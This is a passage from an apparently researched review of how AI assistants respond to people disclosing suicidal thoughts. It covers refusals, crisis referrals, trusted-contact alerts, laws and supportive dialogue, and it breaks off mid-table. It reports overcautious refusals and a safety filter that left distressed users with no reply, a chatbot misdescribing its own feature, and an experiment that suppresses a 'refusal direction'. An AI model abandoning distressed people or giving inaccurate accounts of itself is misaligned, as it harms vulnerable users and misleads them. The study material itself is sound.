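The labels made Llama much more willing to reply, but its replies got worse. With labels, risky replies to the Reddit posts became significantly more common in four of the eight models and significantly less common in none. On the posts from X, labels roughly halved the share of replies in which Google's Gemma-3-27B ignored the disclosure, but raised the share with wrong information from 14% to 63%. The errors included irrelevant or unreliable sources of help and unwarranted advice to escalate.

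The protocol alone significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and the protocol with labels did so in all 24. Both exceptions involved the posts from X. Without labels, each model had to assign one of three levels of concern itself, and the models in those two exceptions may have assigned the wrong level.

The protocol limits the model's reply to a person in crisis to fewer than 150 words. The model should express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, explain when to call emergency services, give the 988 number, and encourage the person to contact someone they trust. It should end by asking whether they are safe and able to reach one of those supports. The protocol rules out general advice, coping exercises and attempts to talk people out of their feelings. Part of the improvement may come from this brevity, since a short reply with prescribed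 contents gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

### A refusal mechanism learned from other subjects

Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals inside six of the models. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, leaving out every instruction about suicide or self-harm. Earlier research had found that this kind of difference gives a "refusal direction", and that a model is more likely to refuse when its activations lie further along it.

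The direction still predicted which posts about suicide and self-harm the models would refuse. Accuracy here is the chance that a refused post scores higher than one the model engaged with, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For outright refusals, accuracy was 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama. Most of the other models refused too rarely for a proper test, and in one of them, gpt-oss-20b, the direction did no better than chance on one collection.

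The researchers suppressed the direction in Phi-4-mini and Llama to test whether it caused refusals. Outright refusals of the posts almost disappeared, while suppressing a random direction made little difference. So these two models seem to refuse some people in distress through the same mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests. Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the models "interpret" the posts as harmful requests.

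Suppressing refusal made risky replies more common in five of the six combinations of model and collection and left their share level in the sixth, which suggests that refusal wasn't the main problem. In a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the models had refused, the share of risky replies rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama. The models also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm. A developer couldn't use this method in a product because it also removed most of the models' refusals of other harmful requests.

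In a further test, the researchers gave Phi-4-mini the protocol but restored the part of the refusal signal that the protocol normally reduces. Refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, yet only 3.7% of replies were risky. The protocol must therefore change what the model writes as well as reduce how often it refuses.

The study is weak evidence because software rated the replies and nobody in distress read them. The posts were written for other people rather than for a chatbot, and each exchange ended after one reply. The newest commercial model in the study, Gemini-3.8-Flash, refused at most 1.2% of posts without offering any help, so outright refusal of disclosures may already be rare in leading products. Goel and colleagues accept that a request for instructions may call for a firm refusal, but say the refusal need not extend to the distress around the request.

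### Replies that stop inviting an answer

A model can also withdraw without refusing. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 American clinicians and trainees to play five invented clients in conversations with the open model OLMo-2-32b. Each client sent seven messages, each revealing another risk factor, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or a past suicide attempt. The participants reworded the scripted messages and rated each reply before sending the next message, rating 829 replies in total.

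The model's replies were almost always sympathetic and almost always encouraged the client to seek support. But only 14% invited the client to say more, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. The model named a specific source of help in 41% of its replies.

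Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and argue that people who have just confided in a chatbot may feel stigmatised by it. The term makes the replies sound colder than they were, since the model did not decline to talk and anyone could have typed another message. The model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation continued. Because each new message added a risk factor, the study can't show whether the model stopped inviting replies because of the disclosures or because of the conversation's length, which might have the same effect on any topic.

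The clinicians' ratings show, as a count of refusals would not, that a reply can contain sympathy, a referral and no method detail and still read like the end of the conversation. Ending the reply with a question would avoid that impression.

### What people do after a refusal

There is very little direct evidence about the people who receive refusals. The main source, *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had ever received a refusal. The paper defines refusal broadly, including replies that steer the conversation to another topic.

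Participants rated the effect of sample refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. With so few participants, the difference could easily be chance. Participants expected the long-term effects to be better (4.07) than the short-term ones (3.49). These mild ratings are a little surprising because the sample refusals came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit.

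The interviews were more emotional. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing something with him, and felt he was "losing a friend". He later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine's safety precaution, but still felt that nobody could help. A third went to Gemini after ChatGPT refused.

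Several of these refusals had nothing to do with suicide. One user had mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another had asked about a prayer ritual. The clumsy refusals irritated these users, but someone in a suicidal crisis may react quite differently.

The professionals worried most about people who already felt hopeless. One thought such a person would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said that giving someone only a crisis number could seem like the AI was "hanging up on them". A third pointed out that a therapist who has to break a client's trust by calling for help can try to repair the relationship afterwards, and might manage it in a way that an AI could not.

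A refusal may hurt more when the person has already ruled out other help. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. Many had done so because they couldn't get professional care or were afraid of burdening other people. A flat refusal sends them back to the choices they were trying to avoid. The participants had all used AI in a crisis and volunteered to describe it, so the survey can't show how common these reasons are.

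In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm that may follow when a warm, attentive chatbot suddenly switches to a script. They argue that the rejection could leave a distressed person more isolated and so increase the danger that the refusal was meant to reduce. The hypothesis is plausible, and some users in earlier research described having to "fight with AI to get empathy". But the paper does not test it by following people after a refusal.

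No study has linked refusals to suicide attempts or deaths, or shown that refusals prevent them. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbot conversations of any kind affected their suicide risk or their use of other help. Developers could answer part of the question with records they already hold, for example by comparing how often people stop writing after each of two differently worded refusals. Silence would be hard to interpret, though, because someone who stops writing may have called a friend, gone to sleep or made an attempt.

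### The case for a firm refusal

A short, fixed refusal contains no method detail, and the developer knows its wording in advance. In the 2024 RAND tests, the three chatbots were asked the six most dangerous questions 1,800 times in total and never answered directly. A longer reply gives a model more chances to reveal something by mistake, and Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe content increased as conversations went on.

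Regulators can also check for refusals far more reliably than they can check whether a conversation is good. Two raters working for Cantor and colleagues independently checked 300 replies and agreed 97% of the time on whether each one answered the question directly. Clinicians agree less often on whether a reply is good, as OpenAI found with its own panel.

Whether refusing is the better choice also depends on how the model would otherwise reply. Without the protocol, some models in *Risk and Refusal* gave risky replies to more than half of the Reddit posts. A small company building an app on one of those models without clinicians' advice might do less harm with a fixed message than with an open conversation. Some of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed had a similar view of chatbots in general. One cited the duty to do no harm and thought it best to defer to human professionals,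 because nobody can know how a user will interpret what an AI writes.

One user found blunt refusals shaming but still preferred them to gentle ones, because they were at least recognisable. In gentle refusals, the same stock phrases were harder to notice because they sat inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. Over time, this made her less sure what she was talking to.

### The case against it

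Most of these advantages come from withholding method detail, which an assistant can do without ending the conversation. A reply that leaves out all such detail and asks "Are you safe right now?" is as safe in that respect as one that stops after the refusal. An auditor can check for the question almost as easily as for the refusal. People can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request, so a firm tone does not guarantee that the detail stays withheld.

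An assistant that only refuses doesn't learn whether the person is a student or is in immediate danger, and it can't suggest contacting a friend or putting away anything they could use to hurt themselves. If the person then asks another chatbot or a forum, the reply may be worse.

Rules that are easy to audit can also encourage the wrong behaviour. An assistant that refused every message about suicide would get a perfect score on the dangerous questions while turning away everyone who asked for help. Tang and colleagues warn that laws such as California's SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, may lead companies to prefer standard, easily defended replies over ones that suit the person. Zuromski and colleagues see signs of excessive caution in a study where only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention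 content.

The harm of feeling abandoned is uncertain, but it is easy to avoid when the assistant can withhold the detail and still ask a question. A bare refusal is therefore hard to justify as the default in a leading product. The argument is weaker for a model that handles open conversation badly. For such a model, a short fixed reply that gives a crisis number and asks whether the person is safe is a reasonable compromise, close to the crisis protocol in *Risk and Refusal*.

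The wording of a refusal may also matter. Users told Tang and colleagues that they minded a refusal less when the message attributed it to the AI's limitations, such as the companion app Replika's message that it is still learning to talk about a topic. They disliked messages that implied they had done something wrong. They also wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing. When someone asks about suicide methods, their reply to that question should change only how much support the assistant offers, not whether it refuses. An assistant could write, "I don't give information about ways to die, but you haven't done anything wrong by bringing this up. What's been happening tonight?"

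## Redirection to crisis lines and other people

An assistant that refuses a request can redirect the person by adding a crisis number, but the number can help only if the person uses it. Assistants can differ in how much they help the person make contact. Researchers have measured how many people follow up referrals from websites, apps and search engines, but they have barely begun to measure this for AI assistants.

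### From a phone number to an alert

The simplest referral is a crisis line number in the text of the reply. In spring 2023, Campbell, Babb and colleagues told three chatbots about a suicidal friend for *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, and only one gave the 988 number. By summer 2024, chatbots were emphasising the number much more.

A banner, like the one in Anthropic's Claude, displays the crisis line number outside the reply, so the number appears even if the model leaves it out. However, *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) notes that eye-tracking research has found that people tend to overlook anything on a page that looks like a banner.

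An assistant can ask which country the person is in and whether they would rather talk or type, then name one or two crisis services that fit. Someone in Leeds can't use 988, and someone who might be overheard needs a line that takes texts.

The assistant can also help the person prepare to contact a crisis line. The man who has lost his job may not know what to say when a counsellor answers, so the assistant could help him write an opening sentence and tell him what the counsellor will probably ask. An OpenAI help page covers some common worries, such as what to expect from a crisis line, what to do if it is busy and how to get help without speaking on the phone.

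In a warm handoff, the assistant could also tell the crisis service what the user had already said, if the user agreed, but the service would have to be willing to accept such transfers.

When the company alerts a trusted contact, the person doesn't have to reach out themselves. This can help someone who can't face making a call, but it also reveals something private.

### From seeing a referral to getting help

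Saltz and Leibowicz describe a model of psychiatric care in which people pass through a series of filters between distress and treatment, and some drop out at each one. People drop out of online referrals in a similar way, because they have to notice the referral, decide to use it, reach someone and get something useful from the contact.

Onie and colleagues measured how often people clicked on an advertisement for the American crisis line and then called. The advertisement appeared beside Google searches related to suicide for 16 days in 2019. Google showed it 16,505 times, and people clicked on it 664 times (4.0%). Those clicks led to 101 calls, or about one call for every 163 times the advertisement appeared.

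That rate understates the share of people in danger who called. The same person may have seen the advertisement several times, many searchers were probably not suicidal, and the count leaves out anyone who phoned the number in Google's help box. The rate still shows that a company can display a crisis number thousands of times and produce only a few calls.

A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, sent people to a page with personal stories, calming activities and links to support. People who had searched for help with suicidal thoughts clicked on the advertisement 6.3% of the time. The rate was 5.1% for searches about troubles such as loneliness or debt, and 3.5% for searches that stated a wish to die. The people who most needed the page may have been among the least likely to open it.

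Even people already on a crisis line's website often don't look up how to contact it. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch national helpline's website, according to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* by Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues. About 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

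There is much less evidence on how many people who follow an online referral reach a counsellor. Onie and colleagues counted calls and the Dutch researchers counted clicks, but neither recorded whether anyone answered.

Most people who get through to a crisis line say it helped. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) describes interviews with 155 users of the Veterans Crisis Line. Nearly 82% called the line helpful, and about 73% said it had helped keep them safe. But all 155 had been referred to a hospital's suicide prevention team, so they may have received more help than most callers do.

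Crisis lines often refer callers to another service, and many callers don't follow up on that referral either. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) reports that two to four weeks later, 35% of suicidal callers given a new mental health referral had made or kept an appointment.

### Asking people why they won't call

An automated system can ask people what is stopping them from using a referral and respond to their reasons. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports the main test of this idea. The trial ran on Koko, an app whose users help one another cope with stressful situations.

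In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Software searched for posts that suggested a crisis, and human moderators checked the uncertain ones. This identified 1,580 people, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group. Both groups saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and the problem they had reported.

People in the control group then kept using the app. The app asked people in the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, and 21.8% said "very likely". It asked the others what might stop them and showed a short message in response to each reason they selected. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), didn't want the police called (42.5%) or felt their thoughts were too intense (30.7%). About a fifth didn't trust professionals, and 14% had no phone.

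At least five hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Only 652 people (41.3%) replied.

| People counted | Asked about their reasons | List of services only |
|---|---|---|
| Those who answered the follow-up | 159 of 325 (48.9%) | 130 of 327 (39.8%) |
| Everyone, counting silence as "no" | 159 of 775 (20.5%) | 130 of 805 (16.1%) |

Among those who replied, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in the treatment group (confidence interval 3% to 46%), or one extra person using a service for every 11 who received the treatment. If nobody who failed to reply used a service, the figure is one for every 23. The result could still be misleading if the people who didn't reply differed between the two groups, and people at high risk were slightly less likely to reply.

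The trial also relied on self-reports. Among users who had told the app that it had flagged them by mistake and that they were not in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service, close to the 44% for everyone who answered. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these users had been in crisis but denied it. Some people may also have said yes after only glancing at a link. Morris co-founded Koko, which gave him an interest in the result.

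The trial can't show which part of the treatment worked. People in the control group were never asked how likely they were to use the services, and that question alone may have made some people in the treatment group reconsider. Neither which reasons people explored nor how many they explored predicted who would use a service.

Van der Burgt and colleagues tested a similar approach in 2022 with people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had said they were unlikely to contact the Dutch helpline. They asked everyone what was holding them back, then gave one group a message that addressed the reason and the other general advice. Each person could then press a button for the helpline or one to exit.

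Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others, but the difference was not significant. People who got the tailored message said they were slightly more likely to make contact later. The trial recorded what people did at that moment, which is better evidence than recollection, but it couldn't detect calls made the next day.

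About a third of each group pressed the helpline button, whereas fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers go on to the contact page. Trial volunteers may be unusually cooperative, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that asking about the obstacle and then offering an immediate choice could matter more than the exact wording of the message between them. An assistant could do both in one or two sentences.

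Another trial involving Koko had a much larger effect. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias et al., 2023) studied people whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. Some received only the 988 number, while others did a one-minute exercise. In the exercise group, 78.0% said they had used the resources they were given, compared with 38.6% in the other group. The exercise group also reported a greater fall in hopelessness ten minutes later. If the exercise offered resources that were easier to use than a phone line, that may explain some of the difference.

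*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) reported less encouraging results from 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts, who were sent several short surveys a day for two weeks. If someone reported even a low level of suicidal intent, a scripted tool offered crisis services and asked about obstacles to using them. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time, but none of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. Many were probably not in an acute crisis, because the researchers had set the threshold low to get more feedback on the tool. The most common reasons people gave for not using a service were thinking it wouldn't help, wanting to handle things themselves, and expecting it to take too much time or effort.

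The clearest gains in these studies were self-reported by people on one company's platform, and the trial that recorded behaviour found none, so the evidence doesn't justify expecting a 23% rise in calls wherever an assistant asks about obstacles. But asking takes a few seconds, and none of the trials found that it significantly reduced the use of help. An assistant can also respond to obstacles that a fixed menu doesn't include. The Koko researchers, for example, left out the belief that one isn't in danger, because they couldn't safely contradict it in two or three sentences.

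An assistant can help with some obstacles to contacting a crisis line. People who just want to chat may prefer a text line to a phone call. In both groups on Koko, at least three times as many people reported using a text line as a phone hotline, though participants were mostly young and had chosen a text-based app. In the Dutch trial, the most common obstacle was feeling that one's problems were not serious enough. An assistant can reply that people don't have to be about to attempt suicide to call.

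Reassurance has to be accurate, though. Koko told users worried about the police that emergency services are involved in less than 1% of cases. That figure may be roughly right for involuntary dispatches across all calls, but it would mislead someone who intends to die that night.

### Help boxes in search engines

Search engines have shown helpline notices above the results of suicide-related searches since 2010. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined anonymous searches made over ten months in 2016 and 2017 in the United States, the UK, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed the notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the United States and the UK, which allowed a rough comparison of searches with and without them.

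The notices had no detectable effect on what people searched for afterwards. Among people who clicked on one, 38.6% later made another search related to suicide, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who clicked on a notice (83.7%) also clicked on other results, so the notice did not stop them from looking further.

Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices do no harm and that any benefit to search behaviour is small. The first conclusion is a little too strong, since a study that finds no significant difference can still miss a modest one. The second doesn't address the notices' main purpose, which is to prompt calls to the hotline. People can read the number and dial it without clicking, and search records don't show those calls. Onie and colleagues mention American reports that the notices raised calls to the hotline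 by 10% in some cases.

People were more likely to search for suicide prevention over the following week when a larger share of their search results were preventive pages, and no other factor was linked to these later searches. The pages may have encouraged them, or people who already wanted help may have used search terms that bring up such pages. Either way, the finding is a reason to pay attention to an assistant's whole reply as well as the crisis line number above it.

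Few studies have examined messages that people receive because of what they write online. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a recent review of easily accessible help for people with suicidal thoughts, included 24 studies, only three of which concerned such messages.

### What current models offer

*DistressBench*, by Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), tests whether AI models give people in crisis a useful route to help. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in English. The user sends one message in 299 of these conversations and three in almost all the others.

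Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, such as recognising the danger, showing compassion or naming a suitable service. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians then rewrote nearly all of the items and added many more. They weighted each item from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. Three AI models judge whether a reply meets each item, and the majority decides. The score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight, so a reply that meets items worth 84 points out of 120 scores 70%.

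The best of the 25 models scored 88.4%, the median was 71.4% and the lowest was 41.2%. The clinicians' replies scored 98.7%, but unlike the models, the clinicians could see the checklist, and they wrote most of their replies by revising an AI model's drafts. A good reply can therefore meet almost every item, but the clinicians' score doesn't measure how well a counsellor would do without that help.

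Models did better at avoiding harm than at directing people to help. By weight, the median model met 94.5% of the items on harmlessness but only 70.3% of those on practical resources. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item on recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. For the best model, the figure was 15.9%.

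A missed action rarely meant that the person received no help. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to a human being in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in 5.5%, which implies that this happened in about 2% of all conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis (5.5% of the 35.3%). More often, the advice was incomplete or too general.

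The scoring rule also affects the figure. The judges scored only the last reply in each conversation, on the principle that a person acts on the message in front of them. In about a fifth of the longer conversations the researchers checked, the model had earlier offered a way to get help but left it out of the last reply. Some of these omissions were probably harmless, because a person can scroll up to find a number, and seeing it repeated in every message may feel like being sent away.

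AI judges make a test of this size affordable, but their judgments need to be checked against people's. On a sample of 75 conversations, the AI panel's agreement with individual clinicians was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.64. The ranking of models barely changed when the researchers replaced the panel with three other AI judges.

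That is good evidence that the judges can apply a checklist, but weaker evidence that a high score means a good reply, because Rein and colleagues found only a weak link between total scores and clinicians' overall opinions. Longer replies also tended to score higher. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. A person in crisis may not read 747 words, and the protocol that worked well in *Risk and Refusal* kept replies under 150. Other design choices also affect the totals. For example, the drafting template called for a safety disclaimer in every checklist, and the median model met only 8.3% of those items.

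Rein and colleagues also examined whether models left things out because they lacked the ability to include them. They gave 22 models pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply met an item that the model's own reply had missed. The models could usually identify that reply when they were given the item, but did not choose it when asked which message was better to send. Developers may therefore be able to fix many omissions by changing what they train models to prefer, although the experiment doesn't show why a model left something out.

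Because of its safety filter, one product gave no reply at all, and therefore no crisis line number, in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress escalated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

DistressBench assumes American crisis services. Its users are invented, so its scores can't show whether anyone would have called a crisis line. Although clinicians helped write the standard, the scores are automated ratings, which rank lowest as evidence.

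### Alerting someone the user trusts

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI began letting adults choose someone they know for ChatGPT to alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to begin the conversation.

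Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message contains no details or transcript of the chat. Users can remove or change their contact at any time. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* adds that the feature works only on personal accounts and follows a similar one for minors, introduced in September 2025.

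This arrangement avoids some of the problems with alerts to parents, because the user picks the recipient and agrees in advance. Human review should also reduce false alarms, but it delays the alert, and OpenAI aims to complete it in under an hour. In a crisis as short as many of those in the Innsbruck study, the alert could come too late, so ChatGPT's suggestion to reach out to the chosen contact right away may be more useful. The alert is better suited to a crisis that builds over hours or days.

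An optional feature protects only the people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that neither the reporter, an existing user, nor her editor had been told about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested that she was thinking of another app and acknowledged the feature only after she corrected it.

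OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. It called adoption "good" but gave no figures. Without figures or any account of what happens after an alert, outsiders can't tell how many people the feature reaches or whether it helps.

The suicide prevention experts NPR consulted saw some value in it. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups, said people in her focus groups had asked for this kind of arrangement, which they could set up while thinking clearly. She found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow.

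Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Many believe they are a burden, which makes it hard to nominate a friend, and a chatbot may not be able to change that belief. She also pointed out that a trained clinician helps a patient work out who the right person is. An assistant could do a little of this by asking who has been kind or steady in the past, and could help the user ask that person before sending an invitation.

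### What California and New York require

Two American states have made redirection a legal requirement for companion chatbots, which are products designed or able to keep up a relationship with a user. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal ideation or self-harm, and to refer those users to a crisis service.

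California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and operators must publish its details. People harmed by a violation can sue.

An operator could satisfy the referral rule in either state by showing a crisis line number in the text or a banner. Neither law requires operators to match the service to the person, ask about obstacles or arrange a warm handoff. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but that figure will not show how many people called the number they were given.

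## Engaged support in conversation

California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, but don't require the chatbot to keep talking with them. In engaged support, the assistant gives the referral and continues the conversation while the person decides what to do. Continuing gives the assistant more chances to help, but also more chances to write something harmful.

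### A supportive reply, step by step

Suppose the man who has lost his job is alone at one in the morning. He can't face telling his family, and he has just asked an assistant about a way to end his life.

The first reply should decline to give the detail he asked for, acknowledge his distress and ask about suicide. The assistant might write, "I won't give information about ways to die, but I'd like to keep talking. You've lost your job and you've been hiding it from the people closest to you, which sounds exhausting. Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

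The refusal takes half a sentence and contains no reproach, so he has no reason to feel caught out. The next sentence refers to what he has said about his own life instead of offering stock sympathy. The question comes last because people tend to answer the last thing they read.

He writes, "Yes. They'd be better off without me." The assistant should not agree with him. It also should not lecture him about how much his family loves him, because it has never met them. It might reply, "A week like this could make anyone feel like a burden. But your family doesn't know what has happened yet, so they haven't had a chance to tell you what they think. Have you done anything to hurt yourself today? You can call or text 988 at any point while we talk."

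He says he hasn't hurt himself. If he had, the assistant would tell him to call emergency services immediately and leave everything else for later. The assistant gives the crisis number this early because he could close the window at any moment.

The assistant then asks whether he has anything nearby that he has thought of using. He says he does, and the assistant doesn't ask how he would use it. "Could you put some distance between you and it tonight?" it writes. "You could go to someone's house, or ask someone to come over and take it away." Moving it himself might be quicker, but he would have to handle it while alone and in crisis, so the assistant may do better to suggest that only if nobody can come.

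He says his sister lives ten minutes away but will be asleep. The assistant asks whether he would want her to wake him if their places were reversed. He says he would. It offers to help him write to her, and they settle on "I've had a terrible week and I'm not safe on my own. Can I come over?" They agree that he will ring her if she hasn't answered in ten minutes, and call 988 if she doesn't pick up.

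She rings back almost at once. The assistant's last message is, "Go and talk to her. You don't need to keep writing to me." In the morning, he and his sister can decide who will look after the item and who he should see about how he has been feeling.

Real conversations rarely go this smoothly. If he had answered "no" to the first question, the assistant could have asked what had made him wonder about it. If he had refused to contact his sister, it could have asked who else had been kind to him recently, or suggested a text line. Every reply in the example is well under the 150-word limit in the clinician-written protocol in *Risk and Refusal*.

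Some of these steps have much better support from human practice than others:

| Step | Evidence from human practice |
|---|---|
| Decline the detail without reproach | No direct test, though crisis counsellors work this way |
| Name the distress | Callers did better with empathetic helpers, but empathy may not have been the cause |
| Ask directly about suicide | Randomised trials found no significant harm |
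| Ask about means and create distance | A randomised trial found safer storage but did not measure attempts |
| Agree a next step and a contact | People with safety plans had less suicidal behaviour, mostly in hospital studies |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence with an AI assistant. The studies of safety plans involved trained staff, who often phoned the patient afterwards. *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals* (Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) notes that the quality of a plan depends strongly on the professional's training. Chatbots have also been weakest at the practical steps. In the studies Kelly and colleagues reviewed, no chatbot spontaneously suggested limiting access to means, and models scored low on de-escalation in DistressBench.

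### Surveys and trials of chatbots

A survey of users of the companion app Replika is the best-known evidence that talking to a chatbot might prevent suicide. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, questioned 1,006 adult students who had used the app for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

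These thirty accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't establish how often Replika prevents an attempt. People can't know what they would have done without it. The survey excluded anyone who had given up on the app within a month and could not include anyone who had died. It also did not ask everyone whether Replika had affected their suicidal thoughts, so other students may have had similar or worse experiences and not mentioned them. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* rated the survey as high concern for bias.

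Replika was also a different product in late 2021, when Maples and colleagues collected their data. It combined a language model with dialogues scripted by clinical psychologists, and when users typed certain words about suicide or depression, it immediately referred them to a crisis line. A script or a referral, rather than open-ended conversation, may have saved some of the thirty.

Randomised trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots avoid some of these problems, but they provide little evidence about people in a suicidal crisis. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) reports a two-week trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, in 160 adults, half of whom used a generative AI version and half a rule-based one. The researchers excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past 12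 months.

Even the people who took part could not discuss a crisis with the language model. A separate classifier checked every message for clear intent to self-harm or harm others. If it found any, it kept the message from the model and offered a list of helplines. It flagged at least 17 of the 81 people in the generative group, despite the exclusions. The trial recorded no serious adverse events, which is reassuring about Woebot's safeguards but is not evidence about engaged support, because the system responded to suicidal messages by redirecting people to helplines.

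Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, had a larger trial. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen more among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list, and the difference remained at eight weeks. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it know they are getting no treatment.

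Staff also monitored Therabot's users, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the app responds to suicidal thoughts by showing a button that calls 911 or a crisis line. The trial therefore supports a supervised chatbot with a built-in referral, which is quite different from a general assistant talking with someone unsupervised.

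Newer trials have not filled the gap. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone, but measured depression, anxiety and well-being. Investigators in another 2026 trial, reported in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*, thought conversational AI was probably best suited to supplementing other care or intervening early.

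*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covers 11 studies. The only randomised trial among them was a pilot of Jaspr Health, a chatbot for suicidal patients in emergency departments. Patients who used it received more of the care that clinicians are supposed to provide. This result is useful, but it may not apply to people outside hospital.

### A chatbot with clinicians on call

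In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tracked suicidal thoughts among American adults who were given access to Sona, a generative AI chatbot for well-being. They asked participants how often they had recently had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer other than "not at all" alerted a clinician, who phoned the person. For a second group, limited to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, software also scanned each finished conversation and alerted clinicians to signs of suicidal thoughts.

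| | First group (April 2026) | Second group (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
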